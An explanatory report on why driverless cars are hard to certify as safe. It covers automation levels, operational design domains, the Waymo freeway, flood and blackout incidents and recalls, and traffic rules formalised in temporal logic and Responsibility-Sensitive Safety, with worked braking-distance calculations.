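# Why autonomous driving is hard to make safe: rules, perception and rare events

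## What has to be judged before a car may drive itself

A driverless car carries people or goods while an automated driving system (ADS), meaning the car's driving hardware and software together, does all the driving. Nobody in the car or elsewhere has the job of taking over. Before a company puts such cars on public roads, and again whenever it adds new streets or significantly changes the software, it has to judge whether the cars are safe enough. Regulators may then accept that judgment, attach conditions or overrule it.

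Alphabet's Waymo runs the largest American service. It operated in 15 US cities by mid-November 2026, though California had barred it from the state's freeways on November 11 and Waymo had restricted its freeway driving elsewhere (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). In September it had more than 4,000 cars running without safety drivers. Tesla had more than 200, in Austin and five other cities in Texas and Florida, according to a monitoring site cited in *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service in bet riders lose 'no control' fears* (Condon, 2026). Amazon's Zoox takes passengers to and from the Las Vegas airport (Williams, 2026, *Zoox launches first airport robotaxi service in major milestone*), and in November it started in Santa Monica with rides for its own employees (Hall, 2026, *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica*). In China,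 Baidu began charging for rides with nobody at the wheel in 2022, in Wuhan and Chongqing.

### From sensor reading to steering command

Suppose a woman steps off the curb at a marked crosswalk when a driverless car is 40 meters away and approaching at 30 miles per hour (13.4 meters per second). Cameras record her shape and color. Radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, and lidar uses laser pulses in a similar way to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Waymo and Zoox use all three types of sensor, while Tesla relies on cameras alone.

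Perception is the part of the ADS that turns this data into a list of objects, signals and free space. It might record the woman as a pedestrian at a certain position, walking toward the roadway at 1.4 meters per second. Other entries cover the crosswalk, the traffic light and the empty lane to the left. Every entry is an estimate that can be wrong.

The prediction software estimates how likely she is to keep walking, stop at the edge of the lane or turn back. The car's path lies 3.5 meters from the curb, so if she keeps walking, she reaches it in 2.5 seconds. If the car holds its speed, it reaches the crosswalk in 3.0 seconds and hits her.

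The planner sets the car's path and speed. Here it might keep the car in its lane and stop it 4 meters short of the crosswalk. Control software converts that plan into steering and brake commands, and the whole chain repeats many times a second with new data.

A fault early in the chain, such as slow perception, can lead to harsh braking at the end of it. To stop from speed *v* within distance *d*, a car needs a deceleration of *v*²/(2*d*). If braking begins half a second after the woman steps out, about 29 meters remain and the car needs 3.1 meters per second squared, which passengers feel as firm braking. If perception takes one second longer to classify her as a pedestrian, 16 meters remain and the car needs 5.7 meters per second squared, close to an emergency stop. The planner made the right choice both times, so an engineer who tested only the planner would not find the fault.

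The engineering association SAE International lists much the same jobs as parts of the "dynamic driving task" in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the source of most of the industry's vocabulary. The task excludes choosing the destination, which is left to the passenger or the dispatcher. Companies group the jobs differently, and some train one neural network to do several at once, but somebody still has to check that the car does each one.

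### Who drives, and where

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5. Four of these levels matter for distinguishing a driverless car from an ordinary car with driver assistance.

| Level | Who watches the road | Who acts when the system fails or reaches its limits | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver, while the system steers and controls speed | The driver | Within set limits |
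| 3 | The ADS | A person who must respond to an alert | Within set limits |
| 4 | The ADS | The ADS | Within set limits |
| 5 | The ADS | The ADS | Wherever a typically skilled human could reasonably drive |

The level describes the role that designers gave the human, not how well the system drives. A Level 2 car that goes an hour without help is still a driver assistance product, because its safety depends on a person watching the road and correcting it. That person is still the driver even if they stop watching. Automatic emergency braking does not count as driving automation because it intervenes only for a moment. The services in Austin, Las Vegas and elsewhere aim at Level 4, where the safety argument cannot rely on a human driver and the ADS has to handle everything that person would have caught.

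A self-driving car has to cope only within its operational design domain (ODD), the places, roads, weather and other conditions in which its makers designed it to drive. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that drives only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour, and all the conditions must hold at once. Deciding whether a car is still within its ODD can take judgment. A highway system that needs visible lane lines may continue through a short faded stretch by using its map or following the car ahead, but disengage if the lines stay hidden for longer. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has a say in the limits. Waymo stated in a filing to the state's utilities commission that the DMV had approved an expanded ODD on November 21, 2025. Service areas can grow fast. In late October 2026, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage within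 a week, as Lambert (2026) reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

Fallback is what the ADS does when it fails or leaves its ODD. Typically, the car turns on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and calls for help. SAE calls the result a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash. A Level 4 car must be able to reach this condition by itself, so it needs backup systems, such as a second power supply or computer. The definition also allows the car to stop in its own lane, which is riskier on a freeway than in a parking lot.

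A Level 4 car can still get help from people. In remote assistance, a distant human gives the car information or advice while the automated driving system keeps driving. If the car stops for a large object in its lane, a remote assistant might look through the cameras, see that it is an empty bag and tell the car to proceed. In remote driving, by contrast, the human steers the car from a distance. A driverless vehicle that needs remote driving to get past an obstacle counts as Level 3, as SAE International explained in *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021).

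The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an exchange with remote assistance that went wrong. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin came toward a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and there were no crashes.

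### What "safe" means

No car can avoid every crash. Another driver can hit it from behind, or a child can run out too close for any brakes to stop it in time. *Risk Management Core* (2023), a proposal for representing risk explicitly in automated driving, starts from the international guideline that some risk is inherent in any product. Even a car that behaves exactly as its designers specified carries residual risk, the risk that remains after all safety measures. Engineers call the car safe if this risk is below an acceptable level, a condition they call *absence of unreasonable risk*. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), UN Regulation 157 and EU Regulation 2022/1426 both use the idea consistently and take human driving as the baseline.

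The phrase does not define how much risk is unreasonable. ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise from a system's limitations even when nothing has broken, offers several grounds for accepting a residual risk. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) compares how developers can use them. One ground is a positive risk balance, which means showing that the system reduces risk overall. Another is that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, which means showing that further reductions are not feasible. A developer may also use the criteria that already apply to a comparable, established system.

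The choice between risk balance and practicability can change whether a car passes. A car that crashes half as often as human drivers do would pass on risk balance. But if its maker could prevent half of the remaining crashes with a cheap software change, the car would fail on practicability until the maker released that change.

Beating the average driver is also a low bar because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026). Manufacturers must show that their ADS poses no unreasonable risk, and the ADS must drive at least as well as a competent human (UN News, 2026). Waymo uses a similar standard internally. To test how well a car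 avoids collisions that other road users initiate, its engineers compare it with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict, according to *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025).

Averages can also hide particular failures. Favarò and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, argue that a developer needs both aggregate measures, such as collisions per million miles, and evidence that the car behaves acceptably in single situations, such as obeying a particular traffic rule. The California freeway ban supports their argument. Waymo reports fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have, and it said that the incidents near a construction site on Highway 101 involved no injuries or collisions. The DMV still found an "imminent hazard to public safety", citing the cars' repeated incursions into active construction zones, including three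 cars that entered one closure.

Favarò and colleagues list twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before it approves a release. Several go beyond crashes. One covers cars that stop or get stranded where they obstruct others, and another covers the car's behavior around pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The reviewers base their predictions on simulation, closed courses and road tests, and data from the deployed fleet later show whether the predictions were right. The paper gives no pass marks, because the industry and its regulators have yet to agree on any. In 2026 there is still no agreed threshold, although a definition of safety is widely shared. In *Safe to Deploy*, a summary for the public, Waymo also says that developers have no consensus on how to build the case for readiness.

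### The argument from restriction

A household robot would need to meet a similar definition, and there is a good argument that a car can meet it more easily. Driving is a restricted activity, and each restriction leaves the judge with less to examine.

The planner produces a path and a speed, and the car can do little else except signal, flash its lights or sound its horn. A household robot with two arms can lift, pour, cut and heat things, and each of these actions can hurt someone in different ways. Stopping is also a reasonable response to most problems on the road, but a robot carrying a pan of hot oil or supporting an old man as he climbs out of the bath has no equally good way to stop.

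A self-driving car must also be judged against traffic law, which specifies who yields to whom, how fast one may go and what a red light requires. Engineers can turn much of this into tests, whereas no comparable legal code exists for household tasks such as clearing a table around a toddler. At Waymo, staff identify and interpret the road rules that apply, translate them into testable requirements and set minimum passing scores across groups of scenarios.

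The operator of a driverless car also chooses where it drives. It can survey every lane before carrying passengers, and it can exclude roads it considers unsuitable. AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reported that Waymo planned to start by mapping the streets and running tests with specialist drivers at the wheel. A home robot has to work in whatever house its buyer lives in, even after the buyer moves the furniture.

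Road harm is also fairly easy to count. Police and insurers record crashes, and analysts can sort them by severity and calculate rates per mile. They can compare these rates with a very large record of human driving, whereas nobody keeps a similar record of injuries per hour of housework.

These restrictions work together, and a company can loosen them one at a time. It can start with a small area and low speeds, collect evidence there, and widen the ODD only as far as the evidence supports. People movers and airport shuttles on enclosed courses have run at Level 4 for decades, which SAE International attributes to their simple, physically enclosed ODD. SAE adds that a system on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, needs significantly more advanced technology even at Level 3. A city robotaxi has the shuttle's map and speed limits, but its roads are not enclosed. How much of the shuttle's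 advantage it keeps depends on three assumptions.

Traffic rules do not always settle what a car should do. A driver must yield to a woman in the crosswalk, but that rule gives less help with a man who stands at the curb looking at his phone, or with a construction worker who waves traffic across a solid line. Where the law leaves a choice open, someone at the company has to make it, so whoever judges the car is assessing the company's choices as well as whether the car obeys the law.

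However precisely engineers write a rule, a car will follow it only if the car, or a person assisting it, recognizes at the right moment that the rule applies. Texas law clearly requires drivers to stop for a school bus that displays its stop signals, and to stay stopped. The car in Austin did stop, but a person gave the wrong answer to a factual question about the bus.

It also assumes that the people who wrote the ODD, the requirements and the list of tests foresaw the situations that matter. In August 2026, as Waymo spread to more cities, its cars were still running into new situations that they had no script to handle, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Under Waymo's own criteria, reviewers check how well they have covered the reasonably foreseeable scenarios that could cause serious injury, then estimate how many they have missed,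 partly from the rate at which new ones turn up. A low rate suggests that few are missing only if the cars have driven in the right places, and for long enough, to encounter them.

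## Limiting where and when the car may drive

A company that doubts its car can drive on snow can keep it off snowy roads and judge it only on the others. The company records such limits in the car's operational design domain (ODD). An ODD reduces risk only if its limits are precise enough to check, and if the car or the people running the fleet notice when conditions fall outside them.

### Writing the limits

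ISO 34503, the international standard for specifying an ODD, sorts conditions into three groups. Scenery covers the type of road, its lanes and surface, junctions, and structures such as bridges and tunnels, including temporary ones such as roadworks. Environmental conditions include weather, smoke and dust, light, and the radio and satellite connections the car relies on. Dynamic elements are the other traffic and the car's own speed. Whoever writes the ODD states which values of each condition are allowed, and can make one depend on another, for example by allowing rural roads only in daylight.

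Whoever writes the list of driving conditions must also decide whether the car may drive in conditions the list omits. If it may, it could drive through wildfire smoke because nobody thought to list smoke. Forbidding unlisted conditions prevents this, but the list must then be very long before the car can drive at all.

Waymo's list for California is short. In Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), the company set out the ODD that the DMV had approved in November 2025:

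| Condition | Waymo's entry for California |
|---|---|
| Roads | All types that ride-hailing and deliveries can use, including freeways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways |
| Speed | All speed limits |
| Weather | All rain, fog and other conditions, but no driverless operation with widespread snow or ice on the roadway |
| Time | Day and night |
| Area | Mapped parts of Northern and Southern California |

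Within the mapped area, this ODD excludes only snow and ice. It has no entry for roadworks, closed lanes, floods or power failures. Waymo has a second set of limits, which it calls operating parameters. It can tighten these for some or all of its cars depending on the time of day, the weather or particular road features.

The limits that regulators approve change much more slowly than the ones Waymo sets itself. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), dated August 14, approved the passenger safety plan for the larger area almost nine months after the DMV had approved the area itself. Waymo can change an operating parameter the same day it decides to. The approved ODD alone is therefore a poor guide to where the cars drive on a given night.

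### Detecting an exit

The car can enforce some limits without a sensor. Its routing software can reject any trip that goes beyond the edge of the map, and a clock is enough to enforce a curfew. Limits on weather and road surface are harder, because a computer cannot check a condition such as "widespread snow or ice accumulation" until an engineer has chosen measurements and thresholds for it. The numbers in the following example are invented, but a working version of Waymo's snow entry would need similar ones.

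Before a trip, the dispatch system closes a district if the forecast includes both precipitation and a road temperature below freezing. On the road, the car estimates how much of the lane ahead is white and how much its tires slip under gentle braking. The software treats the car as outside its ODD if snow covers more than 30 percent of the lane for 200 meters, or if the slip implies a friction coefficient below 0.3. The car then slows down, turns off the main road at the next clear junction, parks at a legal curb and alerts the staff. If two cars in a district send this alert within ten minutes, the staff withdraw every car there. They reopen the district once snow cover has stayed below 10 percent for half an hour. The lower threshold for reopening keeps cars from parking and setting off again each time the wind moves the snow.

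The test has to work before anyone steps into the road. Under full braking from speed *v*, a car stops in about *v*²/(2*μg*), where *μ* is the friction coefficient and *g* is 9.8 meters per second squared. At 30 miles per hour, that is 13 meters on dry asphalt (*μ* = 0.7) and 46 meters on packed snow (*μ* = 0.2). The woman in the earlier example stepped off the curb 40 meters away, so on packed snow the car could not stop before reaching her.

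With a low threshold, cars stay parked after a dusting of snow that any driver would ignore, but with a high one they may drive onto ice. Cameras can also miss a clear film of ice on dark asphalt, so the engineer may have to use a stand-in such as temperature. That rules out many cold, dry nights when the car could drive safely.

Waymo says that when conditions fall outside the operating parameters, the car chooses where to stop the same way it does for an ordinary drop-off, based on parking laws, the road type on its map, open curb space and nearby road users.

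### What restriction gains

Excluding one condition also removes every combination that includes it. Suppose a test plan covers five road types, four kinds of weather, three light levels and four speed bands, which makes 240 combinations. Excluding freeways, snow and the highest speed band leaves 108. The developer no longer has to show, for example, that the car can merge at 65 miles per hour on ice at night. The drop in the count only roughly reflects how much testing is avoided, because some combinations are rare and others hardly matter.

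An operator can also tighten the restrictions on its cars. Waymo owns its whole fleet, so it can stop all its cars from driving in a given condition, such as flooding, at once. No authority could do that with all the human drivers who handle floods badly.

In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, that one of its empty cars had come to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit on April 20, 2026. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. That day, Waymo changed its maps and weather controls to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a raised flood risk. Four days later, its Safety Board decided on a software recall, a formal notice to NHTSA that driving software has a safety defect. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.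 All of them already had the new restriction, though Waymo was still working on a permanent fix.

The car had detected the hazard, so better detection alone would not have helped. The published ODD allowed driving in all rain, so it did not require the car to turn back. Waymo's added restriction is also a proxy, because it excludes conditions that make a flood likely, and the car could still encounter a flood caused by a burst water main on a dry day.

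### Closed lanes inside the map

Roadworks can make a car's map out of date within an hour. A freeway that is open at nine in the evening can have a crew working in two of its lanes at ten. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, and by April 2026 its cars were driving into closures.

The first cases that Waymo reported were in Phoenix. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one car on April 11 and five on April 19 failed to recognize ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. The closures were planned, so information about them existed before the cars set out. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had better ways to learn of closures and respond to them.

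On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. SFist (2026) reported on a rider's post from the next day that seems to describe one of these trips. He wrote that the car had accelerated to highway speed among construction trucks while police chased it, and that he had expected to die.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on May 19. On June 8 its Safety Board decided to recall all 3,871 vehicles capable of driverless freeway operation. The company said the ADS had failed to recognize the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. These causes need different repairs, because better recognition does not help a car that detects the cones but drives between them to avoid another hazard. Waymo did not say how many of the seven events each cause explained.

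The version of the report that NHTSA received on June 17 only outlined the remedy, and Waymo added detail on July 2. The new software recognizes freeway construction zones better, gives them higher priority relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered one. The company began resuming freeway driving on June 25, and every driverless vehicle had the new software by June 29. Public freeway rides returned on July 29, first in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

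The cars began entering closed lanes again in the fall. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, cites new recall documents that count eight such events between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. The last three happened in the Highway 101 closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 came up to a police traffic break, in which officers slow and hold traffic behind their patrol cars while a crew clears a hazard. The hazard was debris, according to Potter in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. The car edged toward an opening and drove briefly onto the shoulder, then fell back into line after officers closed the gap.

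Press accounts disagree about these dates. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, put the two incidents on November 5 and 6, but the recall documents show that the first happened on November 9. The best evidence for the second is a report by Maxwell (2026), *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, written on Wednesday, November 11, which says it happened on Tuesday. The DMV's spokesman also placed both incidents in the week of November 9.

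California's order took effect on November 11 and became public on November 17. The spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, said the new incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" for the May 18 incidents, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo must show that its driverless cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before they can return to the freeways. The company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" but stopped driverless freeway trips in all five areas where it had offered them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It kept testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel.

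Waymo then filed recall 26E086, covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its entire driverless fleet. It filed another recall the same day over police hand signals. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the company attributed the closed-lane problem to unusual circumstances and reported no collisions or injuries from it. At the end of November, Waymo had no permanent remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways.

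It is hard to tell how well the June remedy worked. Seven cars entered closed lanes on one day in May, compared with eleven over 40 days in the fall, but we would also need to know how many closures the cars handled correctly to tell whether the rate fell. Of the 24 incursions that Waymo reported, 15 happened on just three days. Cars with identical software are likely to make the same mistake at the same cones, so one misread closure can produce several incursions before staff step in.

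Waymo can load a planned closure into its operating parameters in advance, if the highway agency's schedule is right. Loading closures in advance would not have helped with the traffic break, which officers set up on the spot. A company can avoid such events only by keeping its cars off the freeway entirely, and the cars must be able to handle them before they return.

### When a whole fleet needs help

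A fleet can run into problems even when every car is inside its ODD. On December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat dark signals as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes, however, a car requests confirmation from remote assistance before crossing and waits at the intersection for an answer.

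Waymo (2026) told California's utilities commission that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable difficulty for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests rose far above usual, answers slowed, and some cars stood still at dark intersections. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. It logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, including repeat stops by the same car. More than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo said the total also includes stops for congestion and other ordinary causes.

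Queues tend to fail suddenly, which fits this timeline. Suppose ten assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they handle 20 a minute. At 15 requests a minute, a car gets an answer almost at once. At 25 a minute, the queue grows by five cars every minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait seven and a half minutes. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to a report by The Voice of San Francisco on a city hearing in March 2026.

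City officials described the consequences at that hearing. At least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, according to the county transportation authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The city's emergency staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold.

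Waymo said the confirmation checks were a precaution from its early deployment and no longer suited the size of its fleet. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there request confirmation less often, and a sudden rise in requests sets off an alert. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". The timeline supports his view, since each car was on a road and in weather that its ODD allowed, but there were too few people to answer all the requests. The ODD did not limit the number of cars to what the staff could support. A company could add such a limit, for instance by capping the cars in service at the number its assistants could handle if every traffic signal in the city went dark.

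Even with enough assistants, the streets might not clear quickly. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that photographs from that Saturday showed some robotaxis blocking others. Staff may have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case.

### When stopping is dangerous

Stopped cars caused much of the harm in San Francisco. Each car was being cautious by waiting for an answer, but together they helped to block the streets. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the possibility that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could get in the way of emergency vehicles during an earthquake, flood or fire. A 2024 California law provides for emergency geofencing messages, which officials can use to order driverless cars to avoid an area, and the California DMV has aligned its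 rules with that law. The messages can help only if they reach the company and the cars can still move, and the San Francisco outage also disrupted cellular networks.

On a freeway, a stop endangers the car's own passengers as well. A driver approaching a stopped car needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, where *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time and *a* the deceleration. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and firm braking at 6 meters per second squared, the distance is 35 meters at 30 miles per hour and 114 meters at 65. A driver rounding a bend, or following a truck that suddenly changes lanes, may not see the stopped car from 114 meters away.

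A freeway fallback therefore needs an order of preference. The car might continue slowly to the next exit, move to the shoulder if it can't reach one, and stop in its lane only if the fault rules out both. The safer options are harder for a car that has just lost part of its equipment. Reaching an exit can mean several minutes of driving on the remaining sensors, and moving to the shoulder requires a clear view to the side and rear. A company that adds freeways to its ODD has to show that the car can still carry out these maneuvers after a failure.

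A car inside a closed lane may have no clearly safe option. If it continues, it may meet workers on foot. The shoulder may be full of equipment, and stopping in the lane may block construction trucks or leave passengers among them. In June, Waymo responded by slowing the car and giving remote assistants more ways to help, so the outcome may again depend on how quickly a person answers.

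## Writing traffic rules that a machine can check

A driverless car has to obey traffic law inside its ODD. Legislators write that law for drivers, police officers and judges, who can decide after a crash whether a gap was long enough. The car's planner has to determine this beforehand, many times a second. Its developers therefore need formal rules, which are traffic rules written in mathematics or logic so that a computer can check whether the car followed them.

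### From a legal sentence to a formula

Germany's road traffic regulation, the StVO, requires drivers, as a rule, to keep enough distance from the vehicle ahead to stop safely even if that vehicle suddenly slows down or stops. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty on which many countries base their traffic laws, has a similar article. Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff point out in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* that the Convention does not clearly define how large a safe distance is.

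In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues turned the duty into a formula in four steps. They collected the relevant statutes, court decisions and legal advice, then restated the duty in precise everyday language that lawyers could check. Next they defined the conditions a computer has to evaluate, such as whether two vehicles share a lane. Finally, they combined these conditions in metric temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true and when.

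Their restatement includes an exception. If another vehicle cuts in and leaves too small a gap, the car has a set time to restore it, and the team used three seconds. With shorter names for the conditions, the formula is:

G( same lane ∧ ahead ∧ ¬O[0, 3 s]( cutting in ∧ P(¬cutting in) ) ⇒ safe distance )

| Symbol | Meaning | Role in this rule |
|---|---|---|
| G | At every moment from now on | The rule never lapses during the drive |
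| ∧ | And | All the conditions must hold together |
| ¬ | Not | Turns the cut-in into an exception |
| O[0, 3 s] | At least once in the last 3 seconds | Sets the length of the exception |
| P | At the previous time step | Picks out the moment when the cut-in began |
| ⇒ | If the left side holds, the right side must hold | Separates when the rule applies from what it requires |

In words, the car must keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in its lane, unless that vehicle began cutting in within the last three seconds.

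Suppose both vehicles are traveling at 25 meters per second (56 mph) when the other one moves across, leaving a gap of 6 meters. For three seconds the left side of the formula is false, so the car cannot break the rule. If the gap and the speeds have not changed by then, the left side becomes true and the right side is false, so the program records a violation.

The program also needs a number for "safe distance". Maierhofer and colleagues take the distance the car needs to stop, including the distance it travels before it reacts, and subtract the distance the vehicle ahead needs to stop. They assume that the car reacts in 0.3 seconds and can brake at 10 meters per second squared (m/s²), and that the vehicle ahead can brake at 10.5 m/s². If both vehicles are traveling at 25 meters per second, the safe distance is 9 meters.

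The choice of logic affects which exceptions an engineer can write. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) uses linear temporal logic, which can express the order of events but not how long they last. Its version of the rule has no three-second exception and requires a safe distance at all times.

Both teams also had to supply numbers that the law doesn't specify. German drivers may overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed than the vehicle they pass. Courts have set the minimum difference for trucks at 10 kilometers per hour, and Esterle and colleagues used the same figure for cars because they found no other. They defined "dense traffic", in which drivers may pass on the right, as eight or more vehicles within 20 meters.

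Human drivers often fail these tests. Maierhofer and colleagues checked more than 2,500 recorded vehicles on German highways, and only 63 percent kept the safe distance throughout recordings of several seconds each. About 37 percent obeyed all the rules tested. Many drivers may be breaking the law, or the formula may be stricter than the law as courts apply it. The recordings alone cannot show which explanation is right, so a developer still needs a lawyer's opinion before treating the formula as the legal standard.

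Intersections need more rules, and the published ones omit more situations. In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff give each approach road a priority value based on its signs. A car must stay out of the intersection if entering would endanger a vehicle with higher priority. Endangering includes making that vehicle brake, or occupying the area shared by both paths less than a second before it arrives. The rules assume that the car has an unobstructed view. They do not cover pedestrians, cyclists or signals from police officers, so they would not help with the woman at the crosswalk or the police traffic break on Interstate 280.

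### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Another approach is to start from what a careful driver does and derive the required distances. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed such a model at Mobileye, a company that makes driver assistance and automated driving systems. They call it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It interprets the duty of care, the principle in tort law that people should take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. The model has five rules:

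1. A car must not hit the vehicle in front of it.
2. It must not cut in recklessly.
3. Having the right of way does not entitle a car to take it. A driver with a green light still has to brake for a car stuck in the intersection.
4. A car must take care where its view is limited.
5. If it can avoid a crash without causing another, it must do so.

The first rule requires a minimum following distance, based on the worst case in the model. In that case, the front car brakes at the model's maximum rate while the rear car is still accelerating. After its response time, the rear car brakes, but only at the model's minimum rate.

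Suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s. The rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² at most.

- During the response time, the rear car covers 25 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 12.75 meters and reaches 26 meters per second.
- Braking from that speed at 4 m/s² takes 26² / (2 × 4) = 84.5 meters.
- The front car stops in 25² / (2 × 8) = 39.1 meters.
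- The minimum gap is 12.75 + 84.5 − 39.1 = 58.2 meters, or about 58 meters.

In general, with rear speed *v*ᵣ, front speed *v*f, response time *ρ*, acceleration *a*, guaranteed braking *b* and the front car's hardest braking *B*, the minimum distance is

*d* = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *v*f²/(2*B*)

or zero if the result is negative. It is enough to compare the places where the cars stop because the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. Once the two speeds are equal, the front car becomes the slower of the two and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

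### Why nobody crashes if everyone complies

In the model, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than *d*. The rear car must then keep its acceleration within the limit during the response time. After that, it must brake at the guaranteed rate or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stopped car must not set off while the gap is too small.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car obeying these instructions never hits the one in front. The car first sets off with a safe gap. Before any collision, the gap must shrink to *d*, which is large enough for the car to complete the required response without contact. The car therefore leaves the dangerous situation either with a safe gap or at a standstill, and from a standstill it sets off again only when the gap is safe. Every later dangerous situation also begins from a safe gap, so the same argument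 applies.

The full model adds a safe sideways distance. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the required response depends on which distance became unsafe last. Cars that drift toward each other while side by side must stop drifting, and a car that closes in on another from behind must brake. In heavy traffic, a car works out its response to each neighbor separately and obeys the strictest limit. The definitions ensure that these responses never contradict each other, and if every road user complies, there are no collisions.

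A computer can check this kind of argument. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) expresses the lengthwise part of RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions, and proves that no collision occurs. The proof rules out mistakes in the algebra, but the guarantee holds only if the front car does not brake harder than *B* or reverse, the rear car's brakes deliver *b* on the actual road surface, and the measured positions and speeds are correct.

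### How far the distance depends on assumed braking

Keeping both cars at 25 meters per second, with the same response time and acceleration, the minimum distance varies widely with the two braking figures:

| Rear car's guaranteed braking | Front car brakes at up to 6 m/s² | Up to 8 m/s² | Up to 10 m/s² | Front car stops instantly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 73 m | 86 m | 94 m | 125 m |
| 4 m/s² | 45 m | 58 m | 66 m | 97 m |
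| 6 m/s² | 17 m | 30 m | 38 m | 69 m |

Response time matters too. Raising it from half a second to one second increases the 58 meters to 78.

The German formula gave 9 meters at the same speed. Its arithmetic is almost the same as in RSS, but Maierhofer and colleagues assumed that the car behind could brake nearly as hard as the one in front. Someone who hears only that a car "always keeps a safe distance" cannot tell which distance that is.

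Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that if the model assumes very hard braking by the front car, the assumption seldom fails, but the car behind stays so far back that it disrupts traffic. They want regulators to set the assumed values, which may differ between human and automated drivers and between dry, wet and icy roads.

### A standard without numbers

In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard on what a driverless car may assume about other road users. It sorts traffic into basic scenarios, such as following another vehicle or approaching an intersection with a blocked view, and lists the kinds of behavior for which a developer must assume a limit in each. When the car follows another vehicle, the developer must assume a limit on how hard that vehicle can brake. When a pedestrian crosses, the developer must assume limits on how fast the person moves,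 how quickly they change direction and how long they take to respond.

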